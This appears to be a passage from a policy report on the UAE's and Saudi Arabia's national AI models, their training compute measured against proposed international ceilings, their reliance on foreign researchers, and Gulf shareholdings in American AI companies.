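The word "sovereign" is fair for K2-V2's parameters but less so for its training, because other developers' models wrote much of the text used in the second stage. IFM collected more than 250 million mathematics problems and had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B solve them, with their reasoning written out. It added solutions by the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 from a published collection. Over this stage, K2-V2's score on the 2025 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school pupils, rose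 from 0% to 47%, and its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, rose from 26% to 55%.

Many laboratories learn from published models in this way, and nobody can take back the skills their models gain. But IFM would probably find it harder to improve its next model if the best Chinese and American developers stopped publishing theirs, so K2-V2 leaves the UAE more dependent on foreign AI than the label suggests. The method may also limit how close IFM can get to the frontier, because the models it can copy from are also behind.

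Only about 2% of K2-V2's initial training mix is Arabic. On an Arabic version of a standard knowledge test, it scores 65.5%, compared with 74.1% for Qwen2.5-72B, an older Chinese model of about the same size. The UAE already had better ways of serving Arabic speakers, so it appears to have built K2-V2 to gain skill and standing in general AI research.

The developers also tested K2-V2 for the kind of problem that ETH Zurich had raised. They gave it the opening sentences of competition questions and checked whether it could complete the next sentence word for word. It did so for 23% of sentences from the 2024 AIME and 14% from the 2025 AIME, compared with 42% and 23% for Qwen2.5-72B. K2-V2's mathematics scores therefore probably depend less on memory than Qwen2.5-72B's, although its training data evidently included some of the questions.

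According to the report, each training step used 1,200 passages of text and each group of eight chips handled three of them, which implies a cluster of 400 groups, or 3,200 chips. They were Nvidia H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s but have more memory. At the speed assumed earlier, the initial training would have taken about six and a half weeks. The cluster may have been outside the UAE, because few of the American chips that Washington had approved for the country had arrived by then. IFM wrote software that detected faults and restarted the run automatically, and it built its own training system for the second stage, both of which are useful experience for a larger run.

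IFM's newest release is K2 Horizon, a family of six models from September 2026. MBZUAI describes them as fully open under the Apache 2.0 licence, with training data and methods released as well as parameters. But IFM's model card, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, lists the flagship's data, training code and intermediate versions as still to come. IFM also has a Silicon Valley laboratory, in Sunnyvale according to Middle East AI News, so it is hard to say how much of the work happened in Abu Dhabi.

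### ALLaM and the Saudi approach

SDAIA, the Saudi data authority, developed ALLaM before Humain took it over. The team added Arabic words and word-parts to a model's vocabulary, then trained it further on a mixture of Arabic and English so that it learned Arabic without forgetting English (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, *ALLaM*, 2024). Several versions started from Meta's Llama 2, so they are adaptations of an existing model, though on a much larger scale than ordinary fine-tuning.

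*Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the ALLaM models were trained on more than 3 trillion tokens, and that over 400 experts and 160 government organisations helped to assemble the data. Saudi Arabia's contribution was therefore mainly the text, and the state's ability to collect it from ministries is an advantage. The American company IBM offered ALLaM on its AI platform. SDAIA also planned to develop entirely new designs, but Humain gave its largest known Arabic project since then, humain-m3, to MiniMax.

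IFM's model card lists MiniMax-M3 as using 23 billion of its 428 billion parameters for each token. The model that MiniMax adapted for Humain also has 428 billion parameters, so its further training on a trillion tokens of Arabic took at least 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is over the MIRI draft's limit on further training.

### Scores beside the leading models

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines results on reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and programming into one index. The flagship K2 Horizon model, the UAE's best, scores 31, compared with a median of 18 for other large open models, according to the company's *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*. In late September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58, and the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro. K2 Horizon is thus a good open model,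 but well behind the best Chinese open models and further behind the best closed ones. Differences in points do not strictly measure differences in ability, so these scores do not mean that K2 Horizon has about half of Claude's ability.

IFM publishes a more detailed comparison, which uses Artificial Analysis scores where they exist and IFM's own tests elsewhere. The table gives five of the results, in per cent.

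| Test | K2 Horizon 375B | MiniMax-M3 | GLM 5.2 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 87.3 | 92.9 | 89.5 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| Expert questions without tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 32.0 | 39.0 | 41.1 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Tasks in a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 70.2 | 65.2 | 77.9 | 80.9 | 80.5 |
| Automating office workflows (Automation Bench) | 25.3 | 20.5 | 26.2 | 33.5 | 34.7 |
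| Research-level physics (CritPt) | 8.6 | 3.7 | 20.9 | 21.0 | 16.9 |

K2 Horizon scores close to the other models on science questions, but the top scores there are all near the maximum. The gap is much wider in research-level physics, where there is still room to improve. The comparison also understates K2 Horizon's gap to the frontier, because neither GPT-5.6 Luna nor Claude Sonnet 5 was its maker's strongest model in September 2026. K2 Horizon does well against open American models, however, equalling or beating Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra on every test for which IFM gives both scores.

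The MiniMax-M3 column allows a rough comparison of the UAE and Saudi Arabia. K2 Horizon is better than MiniMax-M3 at practical computer tasks and worse at science and expert questions, so the two models are about level overall. The UAE therefore spent several years building its own model that is about as good as what Saudi Arabia got by hiring MiniMax. The Saudi route was a quicker and probably much cheaper way to get a capable model at home, but the UAE's makes more sense if the aim is to be able to build a better one later.

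One of the smaller K2 Horizon models, with 32 billion parameters, does noticeably worse. According to the developers' own figures in *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF*, it scores 36.6% on Terminal-Bench, while Alibaba's slightly smaller Qwen3.8-27B scores 79.8%. It is also behind on the other tests listed there. MBZUAI nevertheless calls it one of the most capable models of its type for local use. The label "Stage1" suggests that IFM had not finished training this version, so the final one may be better. Still, the UAE's advantage over other open developers seems to depend on the model's size.

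### The size of the training runs

Test scores show what a model can do, but most restraint proposals limit the computation used to train it. The rule of thumb given earlier provides a rough estimate of that computation. vLLM's *K2-Horizon-375B*, a guide to running the flagship K2 Horizon model, counts 26.67 billion parameters in use for each token, including those that turn tokens into numbers and back. The estimate uses that count and assumes 15 trillion training tokens, about as many as K2-V2 used.

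| Run | Calculation | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Jais 2 70B | 6 × 70 billion × 2.2 trillion | 9.3 × 10²³ |
| K2-V2 | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| K2 Horizon 375B, if 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 26.7 billion × 15 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| humain-m3, further training only | 6 × 23 billion × 1 trillion | 1.4 × 10²³ |

K2-V2 was probably the largest training run by a Gulf institution, even though K2 Horizon has more than five times as many parameters. K2 Horizon would have needed about 39 trillion tokens to match K2-V2's training compute. These figures leave out later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, so the true totals are somewhat higher.

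As of September 2025, the largest published estimate of training compute for any model is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, which is roughly 80 times the compute used for K2-V2. The 3,200 chips that trained K2-V2 would have needed more than 12 years to match it. No comparable estimates exist for the closed models of 2026, but the gap has probably grown. In 2023 the gap between Falcon 180B and GPT-4 was only about fivefold. Since then, the UAE has continued to train models of a similar size while the leaders have trained far larger ones.

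The gap in computation is larger than the gap in what the models can do. K2 Horizon's 87% on a test of graduate-level science is about what xAI reported for Grok 4 in July 2025, 14 months earlier. The threefold yearly saving in computation that Scher and colleagues cite would explain a factor of less than four over that time, whereas the actual difference was around 200 if K2 Horizon used 15 trillion tokens. Learning from other developers' models may explain part of the rest, since it takes far less computation than developing the same skills by training alone. Much of Grok 4's computation also went into abilities that this test does not measure. A laboratory in Abu Dhabi can therefore reach some of last year's results with a small fraction of the computation, but that doesn't show that it could match this year's.

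### Which ceilings would bind

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of the proposals give numbers, which differ by a factor of a thousand.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Licensed or monitored above | Gulf runs over the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (the MIRI draft) | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Falcon 180B, K2-V2, probably K2 Horizon 375B |
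| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None |
| Miotti | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | None |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | None |

The UAE has already trained at least two models that a low ceiling on training computation would forbid. Scher and colleagues set their limit slightly below the computation used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Their example of such a model is DeepSeek-V3, which used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. K2-V2 used about twice that without matching DeepSeek's standing, so the ceiling would restrict laboratories that use a lot of computation to train middling models as well as those near the frontier.

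The UAE could keep using its existing models under the MIRI draft, but IFM would have to plan its next ones differently. An ordinary model with 32 billion parameters would reach the limit after about 5.2 trillion training tokens, and K2-V2 was trained on nearly three times as many. A 7-billion-parameter model could still be trained on 15 trillion tokens, as could a sparse model that used only 4 billion parameters at a time. The draft would therefore push IFM towards the small models that TII already prefers. All of these training runs would still need advance approval from the inspectors.

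Jais 2 shows that an ordinary national-language project can come close to the limit. Its main training run reached 93% of the limit, and the team then trained the model further on new Arabic text and repeated material. About 160 billion tokens beyond the main run would have put the total over the limit, so whether Jais 2 was legal could depend on how inspectors counted this last stage.

The draft's lower limit, on further training of existing models, would restrict Saudi Arabia's main way of getting Arabic models. Scher and colleagues include this limit because they think it is feasible to stop people from making large changes to parameters that are already public, though not to stop people from using them. Humain-m3 exceeded the limit by at least 38%. ALLaM's method could exceed it too, since further training on 3 trillion tokens would do so for any ordinary model with more than about 5.6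 billion parameters. There is no good evidence that a Saudi institution has trained a model from scratch above 10²⁴ FLOP, so the higher limit would affect little that the kingdom does now.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, which would allow every Gulf model so far but leave the UAE little room for growth. A model the size of K2-V2 would reach the limit if trained on about 24 trillion tokens, only 60% more than IFM used.

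A ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP on training compute would not restrict anything the UAE or Saudi Arabia does today. It is about 160 times the compute used to train K2-V2 and twice the estimate for Grok 4. It would affect either state only if it planned to exceed the largest known training run of 2025, which would require a far larger cluster than the one that trained K2-V2. No training run in the Gulf has yet reached even the threshold at which Miotti and Aguirre would require licences or monitoring.

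But their proposals also regulate machines by speed. Miotti's controls begin at 10¹⁷ operations a second and Aguirre's at 10¹⁸. The 3,200 chips used to train K2-V2 have a combined top speed of about 3 × 10¹⁸, which is above both thresholds but below the speeds that either proposal would ban. IFM could therefore train another K2-V2 under either agreement without a licence for the run itself, but the cluster would need a licence or monitoring.

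## Who does the research, and whether they would stay

Either state could buy a cluster many times the size of the one that trained K2-V2, but finding people who know how to use it would be harder. Much of the AI workforce in both countries is foreign, so a national frontier programme would depend on researchers who can leave and whose own governments can sometimes stop them from taking part.

### Why money and chips are not enough

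Large training runs fail in ways that small ones don't. After weeks of steady progress, a model's error rate may suddenly jump, and someone has to decide whether to go back to an earlier saved version, remove some data or change a setting. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, a cluster of 100,000 chips costs about $7 million a day, so a wrong guess is expensive. Other specialists keep the chips working in step, choose the data, and run the reinforcement learning that follows the main training. Published papers leave out most of what failed, so people learn much of this by taking part in large runs, which only a few companies have done.

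Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models credits more than 500 people. Training the largest of those models took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times as much as K2-V2. The Chinese company DeepSeek has managed with a smaller team, so a few hundred people is a reasonable estimate of what a laboratory needs, but not a fixed requirement.

Pay gives some idea of how scarce these people are. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He was complaining about a rival, and Meta disputed how common such offers were. But Meta had far more AI chips than either Gulf state, and it would hardly have made even a few such offers if chips and ordinary engineers were enough to develop frontier AI.

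### Citizens and foreigners

Emiratis made up 13% of MBZUAI's 133 students in April 2022 (MBZUAI, 2022) and 18% of its 365 students in March 2025 (MBZUAI, 2025). MBZUAI (2026) reports that enrolment had passed 900 by August 2026 and that Emiratis were the largest national group among the new students, but does not give their share. The new students came from more than 50 countries, so Emiratis could still be a fairly small minority of them.

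MBZUAI graduates few people each year. Its class of 2026 had 140 graduates, of whom 30 were Emirati and only 11 had doctorates, according to its account of the ceremony, *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed attends Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial* (2026). At that rate, a laboratory that hired every Emirati graduate would take ten years to reach 300 people, and most of them would have started with a master's degree and no experience of large training runs.

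MBZUAI publishes which institutions its professors came from, but its factsheet does not give their citizenship. Not all of its 140 faculty work in Abu Dhabi. Of the 24 who joined between January and August 2026, 13 are resident and 11 are affiliated, adjunct or visiting, according to MBZUAI's announcement (2026). Several of the 11 keep their professorships in Europe or North America. Many of the 24 are biologists or statisticians, and only Artem Shelmanov's profile mentions large language models. Xing's *President's message* gives long-term targets of 400 faculty and 1,500 researchers, but these are for a general university that will also teach the humanities and physical sciences.

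Saudi citizens are better represented at KAUST. They made up 35% of its students in November 2025, or about 650 people, and a record 52% of its most recent graduating class, according to an overview from KAUST (2025). But KAUST also works on desalination, desert farming and marine science, so its totals are only weak evidence about AI. Its centre for generative AI aims to develop models and train researchers. Tareq Amin of Humain sits on the university's board, which should make it easier for the company to recruit there.

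| | MBZUAI | KAUST, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | More than 900 (August 2026) | 1,851 |
| Citizens among students | 18% (March 2025) | 35% |
| Faculty | 140, not all resident (August 2026) | 184 |
| Researchers and postdocs | 254 (undated) | 832 |
| Fields | Mainly AI, with a growing biology division | Science and engineering generally |
| Graduates who stay | Nearly 80% work in the UAE in their first year | Not given in its overview |

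Saudi Arabia has also trained large numbers of its citizens. *Artificial intelligence and the Gulf Cooperation Council workforce* (Albous, Stephens and Al-Jayyousi, 2025) cites SDAIA's count of 779,000 people trained in data and AI skills by May 2025, of whom 9,775 were specialists and 260 were scientists. Albous and colleagues see two tracks emerging in the Gulf, one for elite researchers and one for quickly trained practitioners, with too little to connect them. The practitioners can help a ministry or an oil company use AI. The 260 scientists would be nearly enough to staff a frontier laboratory if they had the right experience, but the count does not show whether any of them has worked on a large model.

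The author lists of the Jais, K2 and ALLaM papers don't show how many of the people behind the national models are citizens. They give names and employers, and an author with an Arabic name may well be Egyptian or Jordanian. The best evidence is indirect. Alexander cites an index of AI competitiveness in which the UAE and Saudi Arabia have the highest shares of migrants in their AI workforces. Together they have 1.1% of the world's AI workers, more than their share of the world's population. TII probably recruits from the same international market as MBZUAI.

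### Visas, pay and scholarships

Most foreigners in the Gulf have traditionally needed a job to keep their right to live there. The UAE's Golden Visas and Saudi Arabia's Permanent Residency now offer some of them long-term residence that does not depend on an employer. The UAE has also set out to attract 100,000 programmers and offer them Golden Visas. Saudi Arabia has been slower than the UAE to welcome foreign workers. According to Alexander, it spent much of the period from the 1980s to the 2010s trying to replace them with its own citizens, and has become more open to them only in recent years.

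Neither state taxes salaries. If a researcher in California earns $1 million and pays 45% of it in tax, an employer in Abu Dhabi can offer the same take-home pay for $550,000. The tax advantage is smaller for Americans, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. The comparison also leaves out stock, which may multiply in value at a leading AI company, and a government laboratory has nothing similar to offer.

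MBZUAI provides full scholarships for its research degrees. It accepted about 5% of the more than 8,000 applications it received for autumn 2025, according to Gulf News' *Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence welcomes largest cohort for Fall* (2025). So it can choose its students carefully, although a good student needs several years to become an experienced researcher.

Before the war with Iran, these policies seemed to be working. Alexander cites Boston Consulting Group's tracker of AI talent, which counted 208,000 international moves in its edition for the last quarter of 2025. About 6% of them (roughly 12,500 people) were to the UAE, double its share in 2024, and about 3% (roughly 6,200) were to Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia had the best retention of any country in the tracker, with more than three arrivals for each departure. These totals must include many people who apply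 AI in banks or ministries, and a frontier laboratory could use only a small fraction of them.

Most MBZUAI graduates stay in the UAE at first. The university reports that 78% of its first 213 graduates were still in the UAE's AI sector within a year of graduating, and the figure was nearly 80% in May 2026. Its 2024 factsheet gives both 90% and 86%, so small changes in this number probably mean little. In 2024 it also counted 28 of its 111 graduates as having stayed on the grounds that they had gone on to further study. The employers it names for the class of 2026 include ADNOC and Presight, a G42 company, but also Meta, Tesla and Bloomberg. First-year figures don't show whether graduates stay long enough to lead a large project, and the best of them will have the most offers from abroad.

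### Laboratories in California and France

The UAE also hires people who don't want to move, through IFM's laboratories in Silicon Valley and Paris. IFM existed by 2023, according to MBZUAI's factsheet, but its laboratory in Sunnyvale, California, opened only in May 2025. In MBZUAI's launch announcement (2025), Eric Xing said the expansion gave the university access to "a talent pool that understands how to scale research into real-world applications".

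An overseas laboratory gives the UAE access to this skill only while it employs the staff. If the Sunnyvale office closed, Abu Dhabi would keep the code, data and finished models, but most of the staff would presumably stay in California and work for someone else. Californian law also makes it very hard for an employer to stop people from joining a competitor. IFM reduces the loss somewhat by publishing much of its training code and data, which others can learn from, though written records don't replace the judgement of people who have handled a failing training run. If Emirati researchers spent a few years in Sunnyvale and then went home, they would bring some of the skill back to the UAE. MBZUAI's *About the Institute of Foundation Models* gives no staff numbers by site, so it is hard to tell how much this happens.

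IFM's laboratory in Sunnyvale is also under American law, and the one in Paris is under French and European law. MBZUAI called K2 Think V2 "fully sovereign" in the same announcement that described IFM's talent as being in Abu Dhabi, Paris and Silicon Valley. Washington could restrict what the Californian staff work on, or what they send to Abu Dhabi, without restricting any chips in the Gulf. If the United States joined an agreement like the MIRI draft, the ban on research into better training methods would apply in Sunnyvale even if the UAE refused to sign. Saudi Arabia is similarly exposed through its suppliers, since Humain relies on MiniMax, Mistral and Cohere, which are subject to the Chinese, French and Canadian governments.

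### Recruitment during the war

Iran's attacks on the Gulf in 2026 threatened the reputation for safety that helps both states attract foreigners. In the spring, Alexander reported that technology recruiters had seen a sharp slump in job listings and applications. He also mentioned many anecdotal reports of migrants leaving or thinking about it, but said it was too soon to measure this or to know whether it would last.

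MBZUAI's admissions are a partial test. In autumn 2025 it admitted over 100 undergraduates and more than 300 postgraduates. In August 2026, about six months after the war began, it admitted 140 undergraduates and more than 260 postgraduates. The total was again above 400, so foreign students evidently did not stay away in large numbers. Postgraduate intake fell by roughly an eighth, which could be due to the war or to the number of places the university offered. More than 40 of the new doctoral students had taken their master's degrees at MBZUAI, so they already knew the country and had decided to stay despite the war.

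These figures are mildly reassuring for the UAE. But a student on a full scholarship risks less than a senior researcher with a family and an offer from San Francisco, and some of the 13 resident professors who joined in 2026 may have accepted their jobs before the war.

Saudi Arabia may at first have suffered less. Alexander thought that data-centre builders might come to prefer it to its neighbours because it was further from Iran and had seen fewer attacks, and expatriates could have reasoned the same way. The attack on Riyadh's airport in October 2026 weakens that argument. All of these figures predate the attack.

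### Can foreigners build a national programme?

This suggests that an independent Gulf programme would be fragile. The people who matter most could leave because of a better offer or another war, and few citizens would be ready to replace them. Washington could also order Americans to stop working on the programme. In October 2022 it barred American citizens and residents from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips unless they had a licence, and many American engineers there stopped work. A similar rule for AI training would not directly bind Indian or French researchers, but those who hoped to work in the United States later might leave anyway.

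Yet foreigners have built national programmes before. Enrico Fermi, from Italy, and Hans Bethe, from Germany, helped lead the American project that produced the atomic bomb, and American AI companies also depend heavily on immigrants. Egypt was far less successful when it hired West German engineers to build rockets in the early 1960s. Israel threatened and attacked some of them, and West Germany offered them work at home. Most had left within a few years, and the programme never produced a reliable missile.

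Fermi and Bethe had left fascist Europe and were making new lives in the United States, whereas the engineers in Egypt could go home to good jobs. Most AI researchers in the Gulf are probably more like the engineers. The UAE can change this for a few people by making them citizens. Peng Xiao of G42 was born in China, became an American citizen and later gave up that citizenship to become an Emirati. If the UAE did the same for fifty experienced researchers, a rule aimed at American citizens would no longer apply to them, unless they still lived in the United States. It would also be a strong sign that Abu Dhabi wanted a lasting programme of its own.

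A restraint agreement could make recruitment easier for a state that stayed outside it. If American companies had to stop frontier training, many of their researchers would be looking for work. Abu Dhabi or Riyadh could hire them, unless the agreement's members also stopped their citizens from doing such work abroad. An agreement that controlled only chips and large training runs would not prevent this hiring, though the researchers would be of limited use without a supply of chips.

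### AI systems that do research

AI may reduce the number of researchers a laboratory needs. Alexander reports that AI agents began to match human programmers in early 2026, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January that AI already did most of the coding at his company. Anthropic later said that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May. The company has an interest in impressing customers and investors, and the figure doesn't measure how much of the research AI did. But programming takes up much of the time of a team that trains models, so AI could save the team a lot of work.

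The effect on a Gulf laboratory depends on which work remains. Suppose it needs *N* people, of whom *J* make the difficult judgements about what to try and how to rescue a failing run. If AI does a share *a* of everyone else's work, the number needed falls to

J + (1 − a)(N − J).

With *N* at 300, *J* at 50 and *a* at 80%, the laboratory needs 100 people instead of 300, but half of them must have the rare experience, compared with a sixth before. Automation would mostly replace the programmers whom visas and scholarships already attract. The laboratory would still need the people who are hardest to recruit until AI could make those judgements too. The UAE would probably benefit sooner than Saudi Arabia, because IFM and TII have teams that could direct the automated work, whereas Humain relies more on outside developers.

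If AI also handled the judgements, *J* would shrink and the talent limit could largely disappear. Automated researchers need chips and electricity, which the Gulf can buy more easily than it can hire experienced people. The leading companies would gain from the same systems, probably earlier, so neither state would necessarily catch up while those companies kept advancing. But if an agreement stopped the leaders from advancing, a government outside it might need far fewer people to catch up than it would today.

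This also depends on who supplies the AI. The best systems for research are American, and the US government showed in June that it can withdraw them overnight, when it suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's models. A Gulf laboratory that relied on American models would need fewer foreign researchers, but the US government could still stop much of its work. The laboratory could use open models instead and accept slower progress.

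## What shares in American AI companies give their owners

Gulf investors can avoid the shortage of researchers by buying shares in American AI companies that have already hired them. The investors publish few of their terms, so working out what the shares give them depends partly on American law and the companies' filings.

### The holdings

MGX is the main Emirati investor. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) counts OpenAI's $122 billion round of March 2026 as MGX's fifth follow-on investment in the company. MGX also joined xAI's $20 billion round in January 2026 and co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February, according to *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (Ya Libnan, 2026). It took part in Anthropic's $65 billion round in May, but the announcement by GIC (2026), a Singaporean sovereign fund that co-led the round, does not list MGX among the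 leaders.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave MGX a paper gain of roughly $20 billion, according to Fitzgerald (2026), *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*. The top of the planned price range valued Anthropic at about $1.4 trillion, and at that price MGX would need to own at least 1.4% of the company to have gained that much. It probably owns less than 5%, because Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports that the prospectus left out investors with stakes below 5% and named only Amazon and Alphabet as significant shareholders.

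SpaceX's takeover of xAI valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, which makes Humain's $3 billion a 0.24% share. In mid-August, Elon Musk's 48.4% of SpaceX was worth more than $900 billion, according to The Standard's *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026). At that valuation, Humain's shares would be worth a little over $4 billion. This value can change quickly, as SpaceX's share price fell by almost a third by the end of July and then rose by 30%.

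MGX also funds Stargate, OpenAI's programme of data centres in the United States. In January 2025, OpenAI named SoftBank, Oracle, MGX and itself as the initial equity funders of the $500 billion plan, but did not say how much each would pay. The US programme is separate from OpenAI's site in Abu Dhabi, which the UAE hosts.

| Investor | Company | Date and amount | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
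| MGX (UAE) | OpenAI | From October 2024, amount undisclosed | Held; MGX joined another round in November 2026 |
| MGX (UAE) | Anthropic | February and May 2026, amount undisclosed | Shares listed in November 2026 |
| MGX (UAE) | xAI | January 2026 and earlier, amount undisclosed | Now SpaceX shares, listed in June 2026 |
| MGX (UAE) | Stargate | January 2025, amount undisclosed | Announced as an initial equity funder |
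| Mubadala (UAE) | Anthropic | March 2024, about $500 million | Current holding unclear |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI | Early 2026, $3 billion | Now SpaceX shares |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Luma AI, a video-model developer | November 2025, led a $900 million round | No sale announced |
| Kingdom Holding (Saudi Arabia), partly owned by PIF | xAI | 2024, several hundred million dollars | Presumably now SpaceX shares |

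Fitzgerald also names the Abu Dhabi Investment Council and Qatar, whose sovereign fund invested in September 2025, as backers of Anthropic. MGX also joined a $5 billion funding round at Databricks, an American data company, according to WAM. PIF has no publicly known direct stake in OpenAI or Anthropic.

### What a small stake carries

A shareholder owns part of a company's value but has no right to its models. MGX cannot demand a copy of Claude's parameters from Anthropic, just as a drug company's shareholders cannot demand its formulas. Large investors in private companies usually negotiate the right to see regular accounts, and sometimes to send a non-voting observer to board meetings. Once a company lists, its shareholders mostly rely on the same public reports as everyone else, so MGX may now have less of an information advantage over other investors in Anthropic than it had before November.

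Anthropic's structure leaves outside shareholders with very little control. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders in general. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects most of the board. Ordinary Class A shares have one vote each, while the Class N shares held mainly by business partners have none. Even if MGX owned 5% of the company and none of Amazon's or Alphabet's shares carried votes, MGX would have only about 3.5% of the votes. Humain's position at SpaceX is weaker still, because Musk has more than 82% of the voting power.

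Some investors get access to models through contracts rather than through their shares. Microsoft has rights to use OpenAI's technology, which it negotiated alongside its investment and its supply of computing power. It also had an observer on OpenAI's board for several months until July 2024. A Gulf fund could ask for similar terms, but the US government would scrutinize them much more closely.

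### Federal review of foreign investors

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury secretary chairs, examines foreign purchases for risks to national security. It can review any deal that gives a foreigner control of an American business. Since a 2018 law it can also review much smaller stakes in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, provided that the investor gets at least one of three things:

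- access to technical information that is not public
- a seat on the board, an observer's seat, or the right to nominate someone to either
- a part in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data

The leading AI developers probably count as such companies. A state-controlled fund must notify CFIUS in advance if it buys 25% or more of the votes in one, and some smaller deals involving export-controlled technology also require a filing. But CFIUS normally can't review a fund's purchase of a 2% stake that comes with none of the three rights. Gulf investors therefore have a strong reason to stay passive, because the rights that would let them learn about the technology would also allow CFIUS to review the deal.

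CFIUS can also act after a purchase. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that CFIUS had forced Prosperity7, Aramco's venture fund, to sell its shares in Rain AI, an American start-up designing AI chips. But MGX, an Emirati state investor, has a director on the board of TikTok's American business, so Washington can accept such an investor in a sensitive company, at least when the aim is to reduce Chinese ownership.

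In February 2025 President Trump ordered a fast track for investors from allied and partner countries, on condition that they keep their distance from China and other adversaries. The Treasury then announced a portal where "known investors" could submit information about themselves before they had a deal to file. An ordinary full review can take 90 days, plus 15 more if it goes to the president, while a funding round may close in a few weeks. The fast track should shorten the wait, but it does not give the investor more rights in the company. MGX can probably meet the condition about China more easily than Humain can, given G42's divestments and Humain's work with MiniMax. However, other Abu Dhabi funds still invest in China.

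### Amodei's memo

American companies also have their own reasons to limit what Gulf investors get. In July 2025 WIRED obtained an internal message in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek money from the UAE and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* points out that he had earlier argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. According to The American Bazaar, CNBC had reported that Anthropic declined Saudi money.

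Amodei argued for taking the money because the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He admitted that the investment would enrich dictators, but thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was too difficult a principle to run a business on. He still opposed large training clusters in the region because they could give authoritarian governments military power or leverage over democracies, whereas a purely financial investment would give them only money.

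Amodei also worried about influence. An investor who might fund the next round can ask for favours without any formal right to them, and Amodei suspected that the largest sums would come with such requests. He planned to take what Anthropic could get on purely financial terms and refuse the rest. The weakness of this plan is that the company would have to refuse money when it needed it most.

Anthropic went ahead, and Qatar's sovereign fund joined its next round less than two months after the memo. MGX co-led the round after that. There is no public sign that the company has taken Saudi money since. The UAE's Mubadala had already bought Anthropic shares in 2024 from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, but that money went to FTX's creditors. The memo therefore marks when Anthropic began to seek Emirati funding for its own work.

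### Does owning the companies replace having the capability?

If a government mainly wants income, shares can provide much of what a national laboratory would, with far less risk of failure. MGX's gain on Anthropic equals about 3.5% of the UAE's annual economic output, and MGX made it without training a model. MGX owns shares in three rival developers, so it does not need to predict which will win. In October 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had asked its investors not to back several competitors, including Anthropic and xAI. MGX has since invested in both and has kept investing in OpenAI. This looks like a bet on the whole industry. A buyer who wanted to learn how one company builds its models would have avoided investing in its rivals, because a company has little reason to share secrets with someone who owns part of a competitor.

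But part of the gain belongs to MGX's outside investors, and MGX would have to sell its shares to turn the gain into cash. The US government could also freeze the shares in a serious dispute, because they are American assets, and a halt to frontier training would lower their price.

Owning shares is much less useful to a government that wants AI for its ministries or armed forces. MGX invested in Anthropic in May 2026, but in June a US order cut foreigners off from two of the company's models and made no exception for shareholders. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in late June, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. The shares made MGX a great deal of money later that year. A longer suspension would have been worse for an owner than for an ordinary customer, because Anthropic would also have lost foreign sales.

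### How much the laboratories need Gulf money

A shareholder with few votes may still have influence if the company cannot easily replace that shareholder's money. Amodei described this danger, which depends on how much of each funding round Gulf investors provide.

Gulf investors provided less than 10% of the money in OpenAI's March 2026 round, although MGX was one of its leaders. Amazon committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). That left $12 billion of the $122 billion for MGX and everyone else. In Anthropic's May round, three American funds put in $2 billion each, according to Asianet Newsable. If MGX invested the same amount, it provided about 3% of the round.

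| Round | Total | Gulf money | Gulf share |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, January 2026 | $20 billion | $3 billion from Humain, plus MGX's undisclosed part | More than 15% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30 billion | MGX co-led, amount undisclosed | Unknown |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion | Less than $12 billion | Less than 10% |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | $2 billion, if MGX matched the three funds | About 3% |
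| OpenAI, autumn 2026, as first planned | $30 billion | Up to $10 billion under discussion | Up to 33% |

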